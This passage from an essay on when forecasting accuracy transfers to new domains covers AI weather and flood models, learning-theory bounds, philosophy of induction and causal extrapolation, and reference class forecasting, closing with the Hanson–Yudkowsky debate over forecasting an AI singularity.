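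Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Three days ahead, two AI ensembles had Brier scores for record heat that were 24% and 21% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (lower is better). Depending on the lead time, the physics-based ensemble missed 39% to 45% of heat records, meaning that the record was hotter than every forecast in the set, while the AI ensembles missed 9% to 21%. After a routine statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as many records as the AI ensembles, but its Brier score was still worse.

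In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts further past the records, measuring the margin in units of how much each place's yearly extremes normally vary. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better two units beyond it. But heat that extreme occurred in only 28 cases, counting each grid point and time separately, and the AI ensembles gained mostly by giving less probability to heat that never came. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. When it did occur, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one, though that comparison is unfair to them for the reason Lerch and colleagues gave.

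The choice of reference data matters a great deal for records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational data, with only 317,268 in common. Their AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one when judged against the operational data, but not consistently against ERA5. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles did better by a smaller margin, 7% to 10% on record heat three days ahead.

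AI ensembles probably now forecast local heat records better than the physics-based ensemble. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast records better, but their search excluded preprints, where the newest results on ensembles have appeared. Almost all the record tests in their review involved AI models that give a single number, not ensembles.

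None of this contradicts the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may be familiar from elsewhere. Local heat records therefore test both kinds of novelty at once, in unknown proportions. The two are easier to separate in a tropical cyclone, because its path depends mostly on large-scale winds that aren't rare, while its peak strength can be rare. Chalumeau and colleagues studied 178 cyclones and found that the best AI ensemble located storms better than the physics-based one for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But the AI ensemble's peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the observed winds. Part of that shortfall may come from the training data, ERA5, which understates cyclone winds.

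Van Velthoven and colleagues also found less consistent results for wind than for heat. At ten days ahead and two units past the record, two of the four AI ensembles were slightly worse than the physics-based one, and a third was worse at every lead time.

### Rivers without gauges

Many rivers have no gauge to measure their flow, so forecasting their floods means predicting for a new place. Hydrologists traditionally tune a model to each river's record, but these rivers have no record. The alternative is to train a single model on many rivers that have gauges and hope that it works on the ones without gauges.

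*Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) shows how this can work. The paper trained one neural network on all its river basins together. The network takes 270 days of weather and predicts the flow on the last day. In some versions it also receives fixed facts about each basin. Without them, it would predict the same flow for a steep, rocky basin and a flat, sandy one whenever their weather was the same.

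Kratzert and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, tested such networks on 531 American basins, always leaving the tested basins out of the training. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the usual score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the river's average flow. Without any training data from the tested rivers, the network had a median score of 0.69, while a conventional model tuned to 15 years of each river's own data scored 0.64. Nearing and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, reported that a network of this kind could forecast extreme floods on ungauged rivers up to five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could estimate them on the day.

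These tests treat rivers that have gauges as if they had none. Rivers that really have no gauges probably differ from those that do, since countries tend to put gauges on large or important rivers and richer countries can afford more gauges. The networks may do worse on ungauged rivers than they did in the tests.

Predicting a new river is also harder than predicting a new year on a familiar one. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) compared the two and found worse results on unseen basins, where the median score was 0.43 both for networks trained on 278 American basins and for those trained on 928 basins around the world. The equal scores don't show that the extra variety was useless, because the global networks had to predict rivers everywhere, while the American ones only had to predict other American rivers.

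Kratzert, Gauch and Klotz (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, argue that LSTMs work best when trained on many basins. Most studies, they say, still use data from only one basin or a few similar ones. Variety helps in at least three ways. A new river is more likely to resemble one in the training data. Quirks of a single river, such as a dam upstream, have less influence on the model. And the worst flood on record for one river may be an ordinary flood for another, so a model trained on both may only have to predict a familiar size of flood in a new place, rather than a new extreme.

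Varied training data still doesn't remove the limit at the top of the range. Baste, Klotz and colleagues found in *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks* that one of these networks cannot predict flows above a fixed ceiling, which was well below the most extreme flows in its training data. The ceiling exists because each memory unit outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the last step multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. The result can't exceed the total size of the weights plus a constant, however much rain falls. A real river has no such ceiling, because the extra water has to drain. The same group reports in *The Extrapolation Dilemma in Hydrology* (2025) that more memory units or more diverse training data can ease the problem but do not guarantee good extrapolation.

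When the historical record contains no case extreme enough, physics-based models can simulate one. A press release in Smart Cities Dive from April 2026 reports that as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of events unlike any in its historical data. The information about extremes then comes from the physics-based model, so the forecasts' accuracy is limited by how well that model simulates storms nobody has observed.

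### A limit on the error in a new domain

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from data, has a general result about transfer. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

It applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a storm will reach Category 5, and error means the share of predictions that are wrong. The prediction rule comes from a family of possible rules, such as all the settings of a particular neural network.

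The quantity d measures how far apart the two domains are with respect to this family of rules. Any two rules in the family may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in frequency over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error across both domains that any single rule in the family achieves. It is large if no rule in the family works well in both domains.

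Let h be the rule under test and h* the best rule for both domains. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most d/2 more often than in the source domain, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus d/2 plus λ, the sum of the errors of h* in the two domains.

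Suppose the source error is 5%, d/2 is 10% and λ is 3%. The target error can't exceed 18%. If λ were 45%, the limit would be 60%, which is no better than guessing. A forecaster in the source domain couldn't tell these situations apart. They know the source error from their track record, and they can estimate d from target cases whose outcomes they don't yet know. To estimate λ, they need the target outcomes, which are what they are trying to predict. Success in the source domain shows that some rule works there, but many rules may work equally well there and differ elsewhere. People who believe λ is small usually rely on something besides the track record, such as knowledge of the causes at work.

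At a new extreme, d can reach its maximum, because two flexible rules can make the same prediction for every storm weaker than 988 hPa and different predictions for every stronger one. Then d/2 is 1, and the theorem allows an error of 100%. A rigid family, such as straight lines or a fixed set of physical equations, has a smaller d because rules that agree on weak storms can't differ as much on strong ones. If the equations are wrong, λ is larger.

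Changing the family of rules can also lower one term while raising the other. A rule that predicts wind from pressure alone can't be right both in the tropics and outside them, so λ is large. Adding latitude lets one rule treat the regions differently, which lowers λ, but it also lets two rules agree in one region and disagree in the other, which raises d.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and the real error can be far lower. FourCastNet's inputs implicitly contained location, so it had no useful guarantee in an ocean basin where the training data included no strong storms, yet it kept some of its skill there. So the lack of a proof that a method will transfer is a weak reason to expect it to fail.

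### Does the best method stay the best?

In practice, accuracy on familiar data is often more closely tied to accuracy on unfamiliar data than such theory would suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of image classifiers on their usual data and on shifted data, which included new sets of photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models that did better on the familiar data generally did better on the shifted data too. The pattern held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

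A strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data is useful for choosing between methods, but all of them can still do much worse on the new data. If two classifiers score 95% and 90% on familiar pictures, they might score 80% and 70% on new ones. The first is still the better choice, even though its accuracy fell by 15 points.

Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of images and for a set of tissue slides in which the new slides came from a different hospital. They propose an explanation based on a simple mathematical model, in which the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way features vary together.

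Weather forecasting has clearer exceptions. The 25 versions of FourCastNet performed almost equally well on ordinary weather but very differently on Category 5 storms. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that two AI ensembles were almost 20% worse than the physics-based one at forecasting ordinary wind two days ahead, but better at forecasting record wind. Andrews and colleagues' results on economic choices also fit, since the flexible methods lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar gambles than on unfamiliar people.

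When a method is easy to refit, its users can check both kinds of transfer by leaving out one place and then leaving out the most extreme cases. They can't do this with a human forecaster, who can't forget selected cases. The nearest substitute is to sort the forecaster's past questions by how unusual they looked when asked, and check whether scores are worse on the more unusual ones. Sorting them by how surprising the answers turned out to be would bring back the problem of judging forecasts by their outcomes.

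## Shared causes: does knowing the mechanism license extrapolation?

Researchers can test a method on new rivers or stronger storms only if they know what happened in those cases. When the outcomes aren't in yet, people often fall back on an argument about causes:

- The method predicted well in A because of certain causes.
- The same causes act in B, and in the same way.
- So the method will predict well in B.

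An engineer who has tested a formula only on short steel beams may trust it for a longer one because steel bends for the same reasons at both lengths. Cavallo used this reasoning in reverse to explain Hubbert's failure, arguing that American output depended partly on cheap imports, which the world as a whole can't have. Both premises are harder to establish than they look.

### Green and grue

The first premise requires us to know why the method worked in A. Accuracy in A can't settle that by itself, because different explanations can fit the same record perfectly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, so every one was also grue. The record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds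 are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those not examined before the chosen date will be blue.

The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words a language starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains this with a second word, "bleen", which describes things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our word "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and nothing in the logic of the two languages favours ours.

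Forecasters face more realistic versions of this choice. In 1970, "American output follows Hubbert's curve" and "American output follows Hubbert's curve until companies learn to extract oil from shale" had been equally accurate. The cyclone models trained without strong tropical storms had no data that could distinguish "the pressure can keep falling" from "the pressure stops falling near 980 hPa".

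Goodman's answer was that we favour "entrenched" words, which people have already used in many predictions. If two hypotheses have the same record, we prefer the one whose words are better entrenched, and people have used "green" for thousands of years. This rule gives some protection against hypotheses tailored to the data, but it describes our habits more than it justifies them. It would also have favoured the plain version of Hubbert's curve over the one that mentioned shale.

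### Bismuth and wax

Goodman also compared a piece of copper that conducts electricity with a man in a room who is a third son. The copper is good evidence that other pieces of copper conduct, but the man is no evidence that everyone else in the room is a third son. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must come from what we know about copper and about people in rooms.

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that every inference from known cases to new ones depends on particular facts about those cases. If some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all of them do, and this is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on measurements of a few samples. The same inference from samples of wax that melt at 91°C is unreliable, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton thinks that general rules for telling good inferences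 from bad ones, such as requiring the cases to be "uniform", end up circular, because without particular facts about bismuth and wax, "uniform" can only mean "the sort of cases for which this inference works".

The inference about bismuth is safe because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties. Facts like this hold only within particular domains, which is why Norton's slogan is "All induction is local." If Norton is right, there is no general rate at which forecasting accuracy transfers. How well it transfers from A to B depends on whether their questions are like two samples of one element or like two kinds of wax.

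The advantage of this view is that facts are easier to check than rules. It's hard to say whether inferences from "some" to "all" are reliable in general, but a chemist can find out whether a substance is an element. Before Lavoisier and others founded modern chemistry, people didn't know which substances were elements and so could make fewer safe inferences. Some inferences fail even for elements. Sulphur, for example, comes in several forms with different melting points.

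One difficulty is that we also learned the fact about elements from past cases, so that inference needs another fact to license it, and so on. Norton replies that science ordinarily works this way, and that nobody has shown that the chain undermines these inferences. That seems fair for chemistry, where there is a lot of evidence at each step. When someone predicts the course of a new disease, though, even the first licensing fact may be a guess. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton, objects that many disputes about inference are about standards and aims, which facts alone can't settle. For example, two people could agree on everything known about wax and still disagree about how many samples are enough.

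### What else a cause needs

The second premise is that the same causes act in B in the same way. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) distinguishes "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". A randomised trial is good evidence that a treatment caused the outcome in some of the people who took part. But Cartwright argues that the trial is no better a basis for predicting what the treatment will do elsewhere than knowing that it worked for any other people in any other circumstances.

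Causes usually need supporting factors. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen. Trials are bad at revealing these factors because random assignment makes them about equally common in both groups. If all the matches in a trial are dry, comparing struck and unstruck matches won't show that dryness matters.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which A and B can differ:

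- Amounts: smaller classes help pupils more when the teachers are good, and B has fewer good teachers.
- Effects: extra lessons help pupils in A, but in B other pupils look down on those who need them, and their results get worse.
- Structure: free bed nets reduce malaria in A because people sleep under them, but people in B use them as fishing nets.

It's fairly easy to find out how good the teachers in B are. Differences in effects and structure are harder to discover, because they may not show until someone tries the policy.

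Causes can also change because somebody acted on a prediction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott retells an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. An irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first it made both landowners and poor labourers better off. But the landowners had to harvest quickly to plant again, and they found it better to rent machines than to hire workers. The labourers' wages suffered. Landowners also had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured them workers. Even a forecaster who perfectly understood how the village worked before the project could have been wrong about its effects.

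Sometimes people can make the second premise true by changing B. *Against external validity* (Reiss 2018) describes how the United States designed its radio frequency auctions. Experimenters tested several sets of rules in the laboratory, and the government used the rules that worked best, copying the laboratory conditions as closely as it could. This works only for institutions that people can design, so it wouldn't have helped Hubbert.

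### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose that in A, X causes Y through Z. To check that the same thing happens in B, we would have to learn that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But then we would already know that X causes Y in B, and we wouldn't need A. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Extrapolation is worth doing only when we can't fully study B, but justifying it seems to require having already done so.

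Steel proposes comparing only some stages of the process, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers look at the stages where A and B are most likely to differ, or at a late stage through which every effect must pass, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

The main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that they do so in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, and a trial would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also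 caused a particular mutation both in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

Trott notes a weakness in a related comparison of how much of the poison bound to DNA in human and rat cells. The human cells were in a dish, while the rat cells were in living animals, so some of the difference may have come from the dish. Reiss objects more generally that the method requires too much knowledge, because the mechanisms in biology and society are often so complicated that scientists can't work them out even in the system they can study.

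Khosrowi's objection matters most for forecasting. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed, and the question was what had caused their cancers. But forecasters usually want to know what a cause will do before it has acted in the target. If nobody in B has been given a bed net, there are no data on whether people there hang nets properly or whether doing so protects them from malaria. Handing out nets to see what happens would make the extrapolation unnecessary. Researchers can still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. The answers may be unreliable, but Khosrowi considers them better than hoping that the two places are alike.

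The circle isn't complete, though, because rejecting an extrapolation takes much less knowledge than justifying one. In 1956, someone with no idea when world oil output would peak could still have known that the world can't import oil. In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) similarly think evidence about mechanisms is reliable when it counts against an extrapolation but much more doubtful when it counts in favour. For example, even if the insecticide kills the mosquitoes in B and people there sleep under their nets, the mosquitoes might bite mostly before bedtime.

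### Correcting for a different mix of cases

If A and B differ only in amounts, simple arithmetic can correct for it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. To predict the effect there, they take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

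P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is an age group, and Σ means summing over all age groups. The term do(x) means that experimenters assigned treatment x rather than observing who chose it. The star marks New York. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula.

The same sum works for the accuracy of a forecasting method. Suppose a method is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. In A, 80% of the cases are easy, so its accuracy is

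0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

In B, only 20% are easy, so we should expect

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The method's accuracy falls from 82% to 58%, even though it handles both kinds of case the same way as before. Someone who knew only the overall score would have expected 82% again.

The result assumes that the method is as accurate on easy cases in B as on easy cases in A, and likewise for hard cases. If the hard cases in B are harder and the method gets only 30% of them right, its accuracy will be 42%. The formula also requires an accuracy figure for every kind of case, and there is none for kinds that never occurred in A, such as storms stronger than any in the training data.

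Sorting the cases by the wrong feature causes a subtler error. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers recorded people's language skill but not their age. Skill goes along with age but doesn't affect how the treatment works. If the two cities differ in language skill because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result may need adjusting. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data could look the same either way, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ.

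Forecasters can easily make this mistake. Suppose the "easy" cases are short-term questions and the "hard" ones are long-term, but accuracy depends on whether the situation is stable. The method is right on 95% of questions about stable situations and 45% of the others. In A, 90% of short-term questions and 10% of long-term ones are about stable situations, so the method is again right on 90% of short-term questions and 50% of long-term ones. B has the same mix of short-term and long-term questions as A, so the formula predicts 82% accuracy. But if only half of B's short-term questions are about stable situations, the method will get 70% of those short-term questions right, and its overall accuracy will be 66%.

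The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi, in another paper called *External Validity*, argues that we have a satisfactory account of when such predictions are good, that some of them are deductions, and that Steel's demand to break the circle is therefore misplaced for predictions. The logic is sound, but a deduction is only as reliable as its assumptions, and somebody still has to find out whether hard cases in B are like hard cases in A. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that researchers can't deduce causal conclusions without assumptions about how their results generalise. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that researchers seldom state these assumptions because doing so invites criticism, and instead "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

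### Neptune and Vulcan

Even a very well-understood mechanism can mislead. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 the Berlin Observatory looked there and found Neptune within one degree (about twice the width of the full Moon) of the predicted place, according to Fourmilab.

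Le Verrier then applied the same method to the other planets. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. *The Mercury Puzzle* (Whitmore, 2026) recounts that by 1859 Le Verrier had found this point was moving faster than those pulls could explain. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, which takes about 4,200 years to add up to the width of the full Moon.

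Le Verrier suggested that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was orbiting inside Mercury's path. A country doctor in France reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun, and it became known as Vulcan. Two respected astronomers, Watson and Swift, thought they saw it during the solar eclipse of 1878, but Koberlein notes that further observations did not agree and that some sightings turned out to be stars. Le Verrier had died in 1877, still convinced that the planet existed. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without any planet.

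Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong, and the error is greatest close to the Sun. Einstein's theory adds 43 arcseconds a century to the shift in Mercury's orbit but only about 0.002 to the shift in Uranus's, which was too little to detect in the nineteenth century. The two theories therefore made practically the same predictions about Uranus but different ones about Mercury. They were a real case of green and grue, and the discovery of Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit gave no reason to prefer Newton's theory to Einstein's.

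Newton's theory still transferred to Mercury very well in one sense, because it correctly attributed about 530 arcseconds a century of the rotation of its orbit to the other planets. The further assumption that an unseen body must cause the rest was wrong. The observations also fitted a slightly different law of gravity. Norton describes how Newton showed that if gravity weakens with some power of distance, that power can be calculated from the rotation of a planet's orbit. By that reasoning, Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds correspond to a power of about 2.00000016 instead of 2. Le Verrier preferred a planet mainly because the same assumption had worked for Uranus, which was only one success.

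Norton uses the inference to Neptune as an example of a strong inference, licensed by Newton's theory. As far as anyone could tell in 1859, the inference to Vulcan had the same licence. On Norton's theory it never did, because a licence comes from the facts and not from what scientists believe. But that is little help to someone who has to decide before the facts are known.

The theory at least made the prediction specific enough to test. Astronomers knew roughly where Vulcan should be and could look for it during eclipses. If each careful search had an even chance of finding a real planet, five unsuccessful searches should have cut the odds that it existed by a factor of 32. Yet the search continued into the twentieth century because nobody had a better explanation for Mercury's orbit, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Everyone Went on a Wild Goose Chase* recounts.

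### Trust without a mechanism

People have often extrapolated successfully without knowing the mechanism. Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of about 18 years to predict eclipses, some two thousand years before Newton explained the Moon's motion. Reiss points out that biologists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand how. Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that evidence about mechanisms isn't necessary for extrapolation, because statistics on different groups of people can also show where an effect varies.

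Several things can justify trust in such cases. One is a long record that the forecaster extends only a little further in time, as the Babylonians did. Another is an effect so large that differences between cases hardly matter. Reiss gives the example of parachutes, which we can safely recommend to people of any age or build because the benefit far outweighs any difference in how easily their bones break.

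People also often know that cases of a certain kind are alike without knowing why. Nineteenth-century chemists relied on the uniformity of each element, although physicists did not explain the elements' properties by the behaviour of electrons until the 1920s. The chemists had seen the pattern hold for many elements and many properties, so in effect they had a record of successful transfers, which is different from a long record in one domain.

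As a rough calculation, suppose we treat every possible success rate for a method across domains as equally likely. If the method has worked in all k domains tried so far, the chance that it will work in the next is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 67% after one domain and 95% after twenty. The number of predictions within each domain doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand more successes in the first domain wouldn't raise the 67%. But the calculation assumes that the next domain is drawn from the same population as the others, and it may be a harder test. Newton's theory had worked for the Moon, the tides, comets and Uranus, but none of these had tested it as severely as Mercury's orbit did.

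Bode's law was another regularity that had a good record at the time but no known cause. It gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, as roughly 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where n goes up by one from each planet to the next. It predicted a planet at 19.6, and astronomers found Uranus at 19.2. It also predicted a body at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, where they found the dwarf planet Ceres. But it put the next planet after Uranus at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. Le Verrier had started from Bode's law and arrived at an average distance of about 36, so even his successful prediction gave Neptune's direction correctly but not its orbit.

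The history of lemon juice shows both the value and the limits of trusting a remedy without knowing how it works. From the 1790s, the Royal Navy gave sailors lemon juice to prevent scurvy, and it worked, although nobody had heard of vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes. Many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy, and limes are just as acidic. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and in 1875 a British Arctic expedition that carried it suffered badly from scurvy. Citrus juice, like wax and unlike bismuth, varied too much for success with one kind to carry over to another. Once chemists had identified vitamin C in the 1930s, they could measure how much a barrel of juice contained before a ship sailed.

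## Reference classes: which past cases should the new prediction be compared with?

Someone who doesn't know why a method works can still ask how often similar methods have kept working. The (k + 1)/(k + 2) calculation is a simple way to estimate this, but it assumes that the next domain comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and somebody has to choose that population. Forecasters call the past cases they use to judge a new one its reference class, and the answer can depend heavily on which cases they pick.

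### One café, three frequencies

Suppose a woman about to open a café wants to know the chance it will still be open in three years. In her town, 60% of new cafés last that long. On her street only 40% do, but among owners who have already run a successful café the figure is 80%. She belongs to all three groups, and nobody has statistics on experienced owners on her street.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, recommended in 1949 using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a new café, this rules out using all the cafés in town, but it doesn't settle whether to use those on the same street or those with experienced owners, because neither group contains the other. Each detail added to the class makes its members more like the new café but leaves fewer of them. With enough detail, the only member left is the new café, which has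 no record.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions, not just those that define probability as frequency. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears if every probability is relative to a description. The café has a 40% chance as a café on that street and an 80% chance as the café of an experienced owner, and both statements are correct. But he concedes that this doesn't settle which number should guide the owner in deciding whether to sign the lease.

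A bank that lends to thousands of cafés can adjust its predictions until they match the observed frequencies on each street and for each type of owner at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions together reduces the reference class problem in this way, but doesn't solve it for a single café. The bank also can't check every possible way of dividing up its customers, because its data are finite.

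### Projects that people keep underestimating

The best evidence for reference classes comes from planning. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman recalls that in the 1970s his team was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. The members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the others had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he, like the others, estimated about two years. The team carried on, the book took eight years, and no school ever used it.

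The team's own estimates came from the inside view, which judges a project by its own details. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which judges it by the record of similar projects. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the eight years a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence. Forecasters should start from the frequency among similar past cases, then adjust for details of the new one. If we know only that a woman lives in New York, we guess the average height of women there, and we raise the guess if we learn that her son is the star of his school's basketball team.

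Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who is mostly critical of how people use the outside view, describes two experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they correctly said they usually finished a day before. In the other, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

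*The Outside View isn't magic* gives two reasons why past cases can give a better prediction than a detailed plan. The planner's model leaves out things that affect the result, and the planner is systematically too optimistic. Experience tends to reduce the omissions but usually not the optimism.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that transport planners' cost forecasts hadn't become more accurate in 70 years. Some of the errors came from honest optimism and some were deliberate, because cities compete for national funds and a low estimate helps a project win. To apply reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg chooses a class of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. From 2004 the British government required planners to raise their budgets by amounts calculated in this way.

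| Type of project | Average overrun | Increase for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Increase for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

The first recorded use was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants working for the Scottish Parliament instead applied the rail increases to the base cost and calculated that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

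Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared cost overruns before and after the change. The average overrun was 38% in an earlier government study of 50 large public projects, and 5% in 39 British transport projects approved after 2003. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners used a different method. They aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

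This is encouraging, but the comparison over time has its own reference class problem. The 38% comes from large public projects in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which overrun less than most. Flyvbjerg's average overrun for roads is 20.4%, and a 15% larger budget would cut that to 4.7%, almost exactly Park's average for the British roads. So the larger budgets alone could explain the improvement in road projects. They correct the average error, as intended, but they don't help to tell a good project from a bad one. Projects in Park's British sample still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

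*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. Iceland's road authority had no clear reason to adopt it because its forecasts were already fairly accurate. Using the method on 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank would have prevented some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. Some critics think overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from bias. Even if they are right, the larger budgets that the method recommends should still help, because it depends only on future overruns resembling past ones.

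### Events with no obvious precedent

Flyvbjerg admits that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. People have long argued, mostly in discussions of AI, about whether it is useful for predicting unprecedented events.

The economist Robin Hanson compares a future singularity with past jumps in growth. His *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) describes history as steady growth interrupted by four rare jumps to a much faster rate: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he infers that another jump would be substantially overdue within a century, and that the economy would double every week to month after it. The advantage of whoever started each jump seems to have shrunk over time, so Hanson doubts that a single AI in somebody's basement could take over the world. He expects people to explain why the next jump is an exception, as they did with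 internet companies during the dotcom boom, and suggests listening to them warily.

Yudkowsky thinks that the experiments on students who predict when they will finish their work don't justify predicting self-improving AI from a reference class. A new student differs from the hundreds of earlier students no more than they differ from each other. Self-improving AI belongs to no such established group, so a forecaster must choose which past events to compare it with, and people choose the ones that suit them. A blogger called taw compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it with past jumps in growth. If forced to choose, Yudkowsky would compare it with the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outpace evolution, when anyone who expected things to carry on as before would have been wrong. Whatever happens,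 somebody can say afterwards that their class was the right one. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and prefers to reason about causes, even if the resulting predictions are vague.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this on a mailing list. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo never required such close similarity and had warned against finding excuses to treat a case as unique. He wrote that the inside view is so often bad that "even a crude outside view is ...". For AI, he proposed a class of past predictions about events that the predictor said were unlike anything else. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess what such a class would show before collecting it, and asked why he shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N.

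In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion. He argued that the two views differ in degree and that the useful question is how well grounded each side's concepts are. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are also abstractions, and one can examine their track record.

Hanson's reference class can settle little about the next jump. According to the figures in Yudkowsky's post, the doubling time fell from 34 million years to 230,000 years, then to 860 years, and then to about 15, which are reductions by factors of about 148, 267 and 57. Dividing 15 years by each factor gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 3 to 14 weeks, compared with Hanson's week to month. With only three factors that differ this much, a fourth could easily fall outside their range, and they give no reason to think that the next jump belongs to the same class.

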